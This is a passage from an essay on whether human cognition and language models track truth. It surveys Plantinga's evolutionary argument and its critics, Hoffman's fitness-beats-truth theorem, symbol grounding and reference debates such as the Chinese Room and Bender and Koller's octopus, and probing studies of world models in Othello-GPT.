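R is the claim that human cognitive faculties are reliable, meaning that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. N is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, and E is the claim that people evolved as current biology describes. Natural selection can act on animals' beliefs only through their behaviour, so false beliefs would survive as easily as true ones if they led to the same actions.

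Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who sees a hungry tiger. Paul needs to run away, but he can do that without believing anything true about tigers. He might want to be eaten, but think this tiger is unlikely to eat him and run off to look for a better one. Or he might think the tiger is a large cuddly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run from it. He could even have false beliefs about everything around him, such as that every plant and animal is a witch, and still eat the right plants.

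It is also possible that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour. If a belief is a structure in the brain, its electrical and chemical properties move the muscles, and Plantinga finds it hard to see what difference its meaning could make. He gives this possibility a probability of 0.7, and supposes that reliable faculties would then have a probability of 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, he allows reliability a probability of 0.9. The overall figure is

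0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Plantinga calls an exact calculation laughable and offers these numbers only as vague estimates. Elsewhere in the argument he reaches a far smaller figure: if each of 1,000 independent beliefs has an even chance of being true, the probability that three-quarters of them are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸. He concludes that an evolutionary naturalist has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including her belief in evolution and naturalism. He compares her to someone who learns that a saboteur owned the factory that made her thermometer. That person can't work out how likely the thermometer is to be accurate, but she should stop trusting it.

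The 10⁻⁵⁸ figure depends heavily on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. The same pair of eyes produces thousands of a person's beliefs about where things are, so if the eyes work well, most of those beliefs will be right. The assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true is also doubtful, because not knowing whether a belief is true is different from knowing that its probability is one half.

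Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that natural selection can act only on variants that occur. Machine guns might help zebras survive, but zebras could not evolve them because that variant never occurred. Similarly, it is easy to invent false beliefs that would have kept Paul alive, but much harder to show that any of his ancestors had a brain that produced them. Fitelson and Sober also object to treating reliability as one property, because human minds are reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others, as evolutionary theory would lead us to expect.

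Their remaining objection is that even if evolution made reliable minds improbable, people could have other grounds for thinking that their minds are reliable. Similarly, drawing the seven of diamonds from a shuffled pack has a probability of only 1 in 52, but someone who draws it should not conclude that there was something wrong with the pack. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) conceded an error in a separate, preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had also criticised, but stood by his main one. His reply to the appeal to other grounds is that people would have to use the suspect faculties to assess them. Fitelson and Sober accept that nobody can justify every observation and rule of inference from scratch, but point out that a believer in God can't either. Doubt on that scale doesn't help in comparing people with language models, because whoever makes the comparison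 has to use human faculties to judge both.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, argue that an animal that uses beliefs to direct its actions needs beliefs that are at least roughly true, just as an animal whose ancestors came to depend on wings needs wings that work. Other organisms can do without either, and bacteria thrive without beliefs as most organisms thrive without wings. Boudry and Vlerick also deny that a brain state could stay the same while its meaning changed, as if one were swapping the labels on two calculator keys. Part of what makes a state the belief that a snake is dangerous is that it leads an animal that does not want to be bitten to keep away from the snake. False beliefs of this kind can be harmful because they lead to action. Someone who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not it is poisonous, and will benefit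 only if it is not.

Plantinga's examples threaten the claim that our beliefs are true more than the claim that they track the world. Paul runs when a tiger appears, whatever his reasons, and he would not survive long if he ran all day. If he thinks every tree is a witch, his belief that there is a witch by the river is false, but he would not have it if there were no tree there. Something in Paul therefore depends on where the tigers and trees are. In a passage that Boudry and Vlerick quote, Plantinga accepts that escaping predators and finding food require devices that track important features of the environment, and denies only that they require true belief. The replies to Plantinga make it likely that tracking and true belief usually go together for tigers and mushrooms, but they don't make this likely for witches, because a mistake about witches may never affect what anyone does.

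### Hoffman's theorem

Plantinga thinks selection is indifferent to truth, but Prakash, Hoffman and their colleagues go further and argue that it works against accurate perception. They start from the fact that more of a good thing is often worse. An animal needs water to survive, for example, but can drown in too much of it.

Suppose, for example, that pools hold from 0 to 100 units of water, with all amounts equally common. An animal's payoff from drinking rises steadily from 0 at an empty pool to 50 at a half-full one, then falls steadily back to 0 at a pool of 100 units. The animal has only two sensory states.

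An animal whose senses are tuned to quantity sees each pool as either "under half" or "over half". Both kinds have an average payoff of 25, so its senses don't help it choose. An animal whose senses are tuned to payoff sees pools between 25 and 75 units as "middling" and all others as "extreme". Middling pools have an average payoff of 37.5, and extreme ones 12.5. Given a choice of two random pools, the second animal finds at least one middling pool three times out of four, so it averages 31.25 while the first averages 25. The second animal's descendants will gradually take over, although they can't tell a nearly empty pool from a nearly full one.

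The "fitness beats truth" theorem compares two ways of using the same senses. A creature that follows the Truth strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensory signal, then picks the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness value. A creature that follows the Fitness-only strategy averages the fitness values of all the states that might lie behind each signal, weighted by their probabilities. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods whose fitness values are 20, 4 and 3, where the best food is rare. Signal A most probably comes from the food worth 4 and signal B from the food worth 3, so the Truth creature chooses A. But B has a 1 in 5 chance of coming from the food worth 20, compared with 1 in 13 for A. A gives an average of 5 and B gives 6.6, so the Fitness-only creature chooses B and does better.

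They then generalise over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. For creatures with n sensory states, the probability that Fitness-only drives out Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is about 33% with four states and about 98% with a hundred.

The food example is good evidence that acting on a single best guess can greatly lower a creature's payoff, but weak evidence that accurate information is a handicap. To reach 6.6, the Fitness-only creature has to know how probable each food is, given each signal. It uses more information about the world than its rival, which ignores everything except the most likely food. The general result also counts payoffs that jump wildly between one quantity and the next. If payoffs change smoothly and each signal covers only a narrow range of quantities, all the quantities that produce the same signal have about the same payoff, and the two strategies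 do almost equally well.

Hoffman and his colleagues take the theorem to support their interface theory of perception, which compares the objects people see to icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon doesn't mean there is a blue rectangle inside the computer. *Objects of consciousness* applies this to seeing a lion: something in the world sets off the perception, but it almost surely does not resemble a lion. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) makes a related case about the geometry and order that people perceive in things. But an icon can depend on a file without looking like one, since deleting the file makes the icon disappear. Even if the interface theory were true, then, seeing a lion could still track whatever it is that eats people, though people would be describing it wrongly.

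There is also reason to doubt that selection would produce such an interface. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for creatures that respond to a single cue. Most animals have to combine several pieces of information to find out what would be useful, and the best way to do that is to form a picture of how things are and then work out what to do. To decide whether to drink from a pool, for example, an animal has to consider how much water is there, how thirsty it is, and whether a crocodile is nearby.

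Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl made a similar point in 2022 using simulated evolution. They noted that perception serves many goals but does not change much when the goal changes. A stick looks the same to someone who wants firewood as to someone who needs a weapon. In their simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

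To see why, suppose the animal also fishes in the pools, and fuller pools always hold more fish, so that the payoff for fishing is half the number of units of water. The table gives the average payoff when a pool of the best kind is available and the animal drinks and fishes equally often.

| How the senses divide up the pools | Drinking | Fishing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, by quantity | 25 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
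| Two states, by payoff for drinking | 37.5 | 25 | 31.3 |
| Four states, by quantity | 37.5 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Four states, by payoff for drinking | 43.8 | 25 | 34.4 |

With two sensory states, tuning to payoff loses its advantage as soon as there is a second goal, and with four, the animal that sees quantity does clearly better. Sorting pools more finely by how good they are for drinking doesn't help with fishing, because nearly empty pools still fall in the same class as nearly full ones. An animal could evolve states that suit both goals, but each further goal would require it to distinguish more quantities, until its senses measured the amount of water.

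Prakash and colleagues answer a version of this objection by noting that their theorem holds at every moment, even if payoffs keep changing. But the theorem assumes that the creature knows the current payoffs and the probability of every state behind each signal. A creature that can recalculate its choices whenever its needs change already has a lot of accurate information about the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, also concludes that vision requires accurate internal models, though it allows that short cuts may be enough for some kinds of cognition.

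### Near things and abstract ones

These replies support trusting perception most where many different goals depend on the same fact. Almost anything a person might want to do near a river goes better if she can see where the bank is, how far away the bridge is and whether something is blocking it. The same is true of other middle-sized things within reach or sight. Even there, selection can favour some kinds of error. Boudry and Vlerick note that some mistakes may do more harm than others, and someone who jumps away from a stick that looks like a snake is harmed much less than someone who steps on a snake. A person who jumps easily will have many false alarms, but will still jump more often when there is a snake than when there isn't.

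The evolutionary case is much weaker for matters that made no difference to our ancestors' survival, such as the age of the stars. Fitelson and Sober say that human minds may work well on simple perceptual tasks and much less well on theoretical ones. They add that this is not inevitable, since a rule of logic that helps people avoid tigers may also work in quantum physics.

People have nevertheless learnt the age of many stars. Boudry and Vlerick attribute such successes to what scientists have added to their unaided minds, such as instruments, mathematics, written records and colleagues who check the work. For example, people naturally think each species has a fixed essence, and to arrive at the theory of evolution, biologists had to overcome that intuition with evidence from fossils and genes that no one person could have collected. The resulting beliefs can track the facts very well,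 but hardly anyone who holds them has looked at the evidence, so most people rely on testimony. The walker can see the barrier on the bridge for herself. If she believes that the steel underneath has cracks too fine to see, she relies on an inspector's instruments and report, and so does a language model that learnt about the cracks from the same report.

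## Ask whether words learnt only from text can be about the world

A walker who trusts the inspector's report has a belief about the steel in the footbridge, although she can't see the cracks. If a language model trained on the same report writes "The steel in the footbridge is cracked", most readers will take the sentence to be about the footbridge too. Some philosophers and linguists say it isn't about anything. If they are right, there is no accuracy to test, because the sentence can't be true or false of the bridge. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it picks out reference. Grounding is whatever connects the word to that thing, and a model trained only on text seems to have none, because it receives only words.

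### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that handling symbols is not enough is much older than today's language models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, aimed it at a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could work out that he had not eaten it. Searle asked whether such a program understands the story, and answered with a thought experiment:

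1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English.
2. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out when particular symbols come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes.
3. The people outside call some of what comes in "questions" and what goes out "answers". The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
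4. The man still understands no Chinese. Because he is doing everything that a computer running the program would do, running a program can't be enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and works outdoors. The man is then the whole system, and he still has no idea that one of the symbols stands for hamburgers. Another reply is that the computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle imagines the man in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes.

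Neither answer is decisive. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either, so a part's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole lacks it. Searle thinks that brains understand because of their particular causal powers, and he leaves open whether other materials could have them. He doesn't say what those powers are, so nobody can use his account to test whether a neural network has them.

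The robot is the more useful case for truth-tracking. Suppose its camera faces the footbridge, and the rules lead the man to pass out the Chinese for "closed" when the barrier is up. His output would have been different if the barrier had been down, so it depends on the bridge, as the walker's answer does. If Searle is right that the man still understands nothing, a system can track a fact without understanding it.

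### The dictionary loop

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the Chinese room into a problem about learning. He describes someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything but symbols. Someone who already speaks a language might work out the meanings as codebreakers do, by counting word frequencies and guessing what the writers were likely to be discussing. Harnad thinks that someone learning a first language this way would have no chance, and adds in a note that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Learning a first language from text alone is close to how a base model learns.

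His solution starts with the senses. A creature first forms copies of what reaches its eyes, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules, giraffes and anything else it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. If it has learnt "stripes" in the same way, and somebody tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it met. So a learner can have words for things it has never met, as long as they can be described in words already tied to things it can recognise.

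Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise things from sensory images paired with names. Training on captioned photographs is a large-scale version of this proposal, so his argument is much stronger against models trained only on text than against models that also take images.

Ordinary text also contains more than a dictionary does. It records which things people found together, what happened after what, and what people did about it. A detailed enough pattern of relations may fit very few things besides the real ones, but it can still fit more than one. An unlabelled map could match two islands of the same shape, and studying it more closely would not show which one it depicts. That depends on something outside the map, such as where the mapmaker was when she drew it.

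### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the problem to language models directly. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the tongue, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers are trying to convey. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. Bender and Koller claim that expressions alone, however many, do not contain enough information to learn M.

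In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict how one speaker, B, will answer the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

- Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to sound like B and hang together.
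- A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult that she has invented, and asks for B's experiences with it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't build one. It sends the kind of praise that B used to send. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
- Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

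When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to answer. Assistants in 2026 can give sensible advice about bears and discuss catapult design. But the octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a model's training text contains many accounts of bears, ropes and weapons. Assistants have also had post-training, and Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from reading-comprehension exercises, because these specify how one piece of text relates to another.

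"Climbing towards NLU" argues that more text would not help the octopus in its thought experiment. People keep wanting to communicate new things, so an octopus that didn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but models regularly give good answers to messages that nobody has sent before.

Another of their examples has a similar weakness. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without ever showing it a program running. They argue that the model could not learn what a program does. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests provide partial grounding, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped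 it to identify and interpret them. Models trained on code can now often work out what a short program will print, even though nobody built a detector for unit tests into them.

The remaining claim is that even perfect replies would mean nothing. No test of the replies can settle it, because it depends on what gives words their meaning.

### Inheriting a name

Since the 1970s many philosophers have held that people can refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, what a name refers to depends mostly on the name's history. Somebody gave the name to a thing, others picked it up from that person, and so on down to the present speaker. Philosophers call this view externalism because the connection between the name and the thing lies largely outside the speaker's head.

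Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use an example set at a picnic to show how words refer. Ants crawling across the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name leads back to Peano. His beliefs can't be what connects him to Peano, since the only substantial one he has is true of Gödel.

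A model trained on the sentence that Luke read may produce the same falsehood. Its input was a string of letters, but a person wrote that string about Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the model's "Peano" refers to him if the model belongs to the community of speakers who use the name. They have no decisive argument that it belongs, but they compare it to an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with anyone is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learnt to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano.

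Izzy is human and wants to get out, which may be why we so easily accept him as a speaker. The case still shows that a lack of sensory contact would not in itself stop a model's words from referring.

The need for intentions is a more serious obstacle. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Otherwise, a person who heard of Napoleon and gave the name to her pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor when she used it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intention to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have them.

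Those who argue that models can refer either weaken Kripke's condition on the speaker's intention or drop it. Mandelkern and Linzen note that small children refer to things without thinking explicitly about their linguistic community, so the required intention can be at most implicit. They leave open whether models have it. Koch defends reference on Kripke's lines in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025). As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text, and this design keeps the use of a name steady, which was the purpose of Kripke's condition. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself. Human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second.

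A photocopier has no intentions, yet a photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from cases like this and ask how far the point extends to language models, which mostly don't copy. A program that picked words at random from its source text might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have meaning, they say, but the sentence would not, because only chance put the words together. A slightly better program, which takes a sentence and swaps one name for another, might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

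Lederman and Mahowald use a rough test of whether a program passes on a feature of its source text. They ask whether the output would have had the feature if the source had it, and lacked it if the source lacked it. This test has the same form as the tracking conditions, but with features of a text in place of facts about the world. A model that passes it can write meaningful sentences about a footbridge even if those sentences do not depend on the state of the footbridge.

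Names that a model invents are harder to explain by inheritance. Asked for a story about a historical figure under an invented name, a model may write about the French revolutionary Robespierre as "Marion Starlight", a name nobody had used for him before. On the standard theory, to introduce a name you must intend to refer to something by it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who thinks a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for a more modest response, that most model text has inherited meaning but the invented names don't refer. Either way, the problem doesn't arise for names already in use, such as a footbridge's name that appeared in the newspaper.

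*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that the appeal to history risks making reference look too thin, as if it were just a chain from an output back through training data to a human speaker and an object. The objection is fair, but the argument works because reference is thin. Luke needs so little to refer to Peano that it's hard to find a good reason to deny that a model can do the same. For the same reason, saying that a model can refer to something tells us very little about what the model can do.

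### What training rewards

According to some theories of representation, what a system's internal state represents depends on its function as well as its causal history. If natural selection favoured a state of a frog's brain for its role in catching flies, that state can represent a fly even when a passing bee triggers it, in which case the frog has made a mistake. A theory based only on causes would imply that the state correctly represents "fly or bee".

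Training a network is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that improve the score. In 2021 Patrick Butlin doubted that next-token prediction could give a network's states the function of representing the world, because the score depends only on which words come next. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that post-training can. When raters prefer factually accurate answers, training favours the internal states that help to produce them, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. It follows, as Millière and Buckner point out, that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A model that learnt only from text could represent a bridge, and a model with a camera might not, if nothing in its training had rewarded accuracy about the world.

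Lederman and Mahowald object that base models already produce text that seems meaningful, which is hard to explain if reference begins with post-training. Raters also make mistakes, and one who wrongly believes that the footbridge is open will reward the answer "open". Automatic checks avoid this problem for code and arithmetic, but they aren't available for most statements about the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They argue that ordinary training meets the requirement of selection, and that models also meet the conditions set by the other main theories of representation. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers read the positions of pieces on a game board from the internal states of a network trained only on lists of moves.

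### Meaning without objects, and thought without senses

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a word can have meaning without referring to an object. The world contains no perpetual motion machines, and nobody can point at justice, but both terms are meaningful because of how they relate to other concepts. Understanding the term "perpetual motion machine", for example, involves knowing that such a machine would run for ever without fuel. Text contains plenty of evidence about such relations, so a model can learn them.

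The theory works best for the words they chose as examples. A thought experiment of Putnam's about "water" poses a problem for it. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Before chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "This is water", yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Relations between words don't fix which liquid a word refers to, just as the unlabelled map doesn't fix which island it depicts. Millière and Buckner add that an early version of the theory, by the philosopher Ned Block, also required links to perception and behaviour, which text-only models don't have in any straightforward sense.

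In 2023 David Chalmers argued that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that can think but can't perceive anything. Avicenna had imagined a similar case in the eleventh century. He described a man created floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, and held that this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers concludes that the lack of sensory grounding does not by itself show that language models can't think or understand.

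This is a good reply to the claim that thought requires senses, but it helps much less with thoughts about a particular footbridge. A pure thinker could know that it exists, or that 12 divided by 3 is 4, without any information from outside. But with no connection to the footbridge, it could not think about that bridge, let alone find out whether it is open. A language model isn't quite so isolated, because text connects it to the bridge.

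### What words alone can teach

Experiments can show how much people learn about the world from other people's words. People who have been blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others say. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke supposed that blind people could learn isolated facts, such as the colour of marigolds, but would not really understand colour. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues tested this by asking blind and sighted adults about the colours of real and invented objects.

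The results were nearly the opposite of what Locke's followers would expect. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also gave similar explanations for this, and reasoned in the same way about made-up objects.

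An earlier study suggests how blind people learn what animals look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, among other tasks. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. Yet colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words, so the blind participants should have done best on it if they had simply remembered descriptions. Instead, they seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

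Blind people can still touch things, hear them and move among them, so these studies show only that words can partly make up for one missing sense. Text-only models are a stricter test. Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined several, including BERT, an early Google model. They measured how far apart the models placed different colour words and compared this with distances in CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which colours that look alike lie close together. The two patterns matched significantly, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones, although the models had never processed an image.

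Marjieh and colleagues extended this to GPT models in 2024. They asked the models to judge how similar pairs of stimuli were in six domains, including colour, pitch and taste, and the answers correlated with human judgments in all six. GPT-4's training on images as well as text did not reliably give it an advantage in the visual domain.

Xu and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits using many more words, about 4,442. People had already rated the words on many scales, such as how pleasant the thing is, how strongly they experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it. There were two sets of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The models' ratings were most like people's on features that have little to do with the body, less like them on sensory features,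 and least like them on features involving movement. Models trained on images came closer to people's ratings on the visual scales.

The two studies' findings differ on the benefit of images, perhaps because their tasks differed. Colours have numerical codes and musical notes have names, so text describes them more systematically than most things. Few people, however, write down how much they use their feet when dealing with a flower. All these models are several generations old, so the gaps may well have narrowed since. Even a wide gap would not show that a model's word "flower" fails to refer to flowers. Somebody with no sense of smell would also give "flower" unusual ratings, but she can still talk about flowers.

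The colour results are a good example of inherited tracking. If human eyes had sorted light differently, people would have written different things about colour, and the models trained on that text would have learnt a different arrangement of colour words.

### How much people take on trust

Human knowledge also depends heavily on what other people have seen. A person knows her own date of birth because somebody told her, and unless she has been to Antarctica, she knows it exists for the same reason. A typical English speaker, in Putnam's example, can't tell an elm from a beech, but she can still use both words and rely on experts to know which tree is which. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word must already refer to beeches. There is no agreed way to count beliefs, but most of those about history, geography and science must rest on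 testimony.

The same goes for mathematics. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Very few of them have worked through the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The rest are right because mathematicians checked the proof and others passed on the result. A language model that answers without writing out any steps is probably in much the same position. It gives the answer that appeared in the kinds of text that tend to be reliable. When asked for reasons, the model can often supply some, but those reasons did not produce the original answer.

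A model also draws on many writers, which can cancel out mistakes they made independently but not mistakes they all share.

The main difference is that people who learn a word from testimony already connect other words with things, while a text-only model starts without any such connections. Someone who has only been told what a zebra is, for example, has usually seen horses and stripes. This difference matters a great deal when the task is to find a barrier described as "the red thing beside the gate", very little when the question is where Peano was born, and not at all when the subject is Fermat's theorem.

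### Reference and tracking come apart

Luke's message refers to Peano but does not track who proved the theorem. If Peano or someone else had proved it instead of Gödel, Luke would have sent the same words as long as he had read the same sentence. Lederman and Mahowald imagine the opposite case, a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain and whose croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. The croak tracks whether rain is coming, so anyone could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog has not used the English word.

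Deciding what a model's words refer to therefore doesn't settle how well its statements track the truth. When a model trained on last year's newspaper produces "The footbridge is open", the sentence may well be about the footbridge, by way of a reporter who once stood beside it. The likelihood ratio is 2.3 whether or not it is. Training the same model on a million captioned photographs of bridges would give its word "bridge" a better claim to be grounded by Harnad's standard, but it wouldn't change that ratio. Reynolds makes the corresponding point about correction, that a system's representations can have content even if the system cannot detect a fresh error. A simple switch that trips when the barrier comes down has no words, but it would track the closure much better than the model.

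## Look inside for a model of the world

A switch on the footbridge can signal only that the barrier is down. Someone who knows the town can work out from this that the quickest way to the station is now over the road bridge, and that the café on the far bank will probably be quiet. To do this, she needs something in her head in which the places are connected roughly as they are in the town. Researchers call this a world model. Millière and Buckner define it minimally, as a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the environment and that the system's success depends on.

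World models matter for truth-tracking because facts are connected. If a system has a world model, changing one fact should change every answer that depends on it, including answers to questions that never came up in training.

It is an example of the redescription fallacy to conclude that next-token training could not produce a model of the world. Natural selection favors animals only for leaving descendants, yet it produced humans, who can read maps.

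Good answers don't settle the question either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies in a giant database of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can't work this way, because they can memorise only so much. But they could still rely on shallow regularities that happen to give the right answers to familiar questions. To find out whether they do, researchers have to examine what happens inside the network or devise tests where relying on such regularities gives wrong answers.

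### How to test for a representation

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. According to Millière and Buckner, a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. They illustrate this with grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to supply "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

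- To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that receives the activations and guesses whether the subject is singular or plural. If it guesses well on new sentences, the activations carry that information.
- To test for use, researchers intervene. They erase or alter the part of the activations that carries the information and leave the rest alone. If the model then produces verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was using the information.

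A representation must also be able to be wrong, as the frog's is when a bee triggers it. Probes and interventions can't establish what would count as an error, because that depends on the state's function. Once researchers know the function, they can use these methods to trace particular mistakes. If a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", they can check whether the probe classifies the subject as singular. If it does, and shifting the activations towards "plural" changes the verb to "are", a false representation probably caused the mistake.

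A probe can also mislead, because it is itself a trained program and may learn to do the task instead of reading off what the network has computed. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, checked for this. He trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot. About three-quarters of the way through training, the model began to write correct programs for more than 90% of prompts, and a probe could read the robot's direction from the model's activations. Jin then changed what the instructions meant, and the probe did not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that the model, not the probe, had been keeping track of the robot.

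### A board that nobody described

The best-known use of these methods is the experiment with the board game Othello that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can alter many squares, but the written record of a game gives only the square where each new disc went.

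Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Nothing in its input described the board, stated the rules or indicated that C4 is next to C5. One version learnt from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the random-game version's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the possible games.

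They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares in the random-game network, and about 26% in an untrained one. To find out whether the network used this information, they intervened on it:

1. They gave Othello-GPT an unfinished game and recorded which moves it predicted.
2. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as the other colour.
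3. They let the network finish its computation, and compared its new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68. The intervention worked just as well when no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network could not have been recalling similar positions from training.

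The successful probe was itself a small neural network, so it had more scope to work out the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. Othello-GPT's activations represent each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the same disc changes category every turn. Simple probes trained on these categories classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for those trained on black and white. Probes can therefore miss a world model if they are trained on the wrong categories.

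Othello-GPT's internal model of the board is nevertheless untidy. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. They suggest that a shortcut may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. According to Millière and Buckner, later work indicates that the network works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable answer, rather than a single method. For example, when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then outweigh it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, whereas a person who understood the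 game would see that all the rows work the same way.

There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to play out possible future moves, which some researchers require of a world model. But its training only required legal moves, so looking ahead would not have helped. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a network trained on chess does look several moves ahead.

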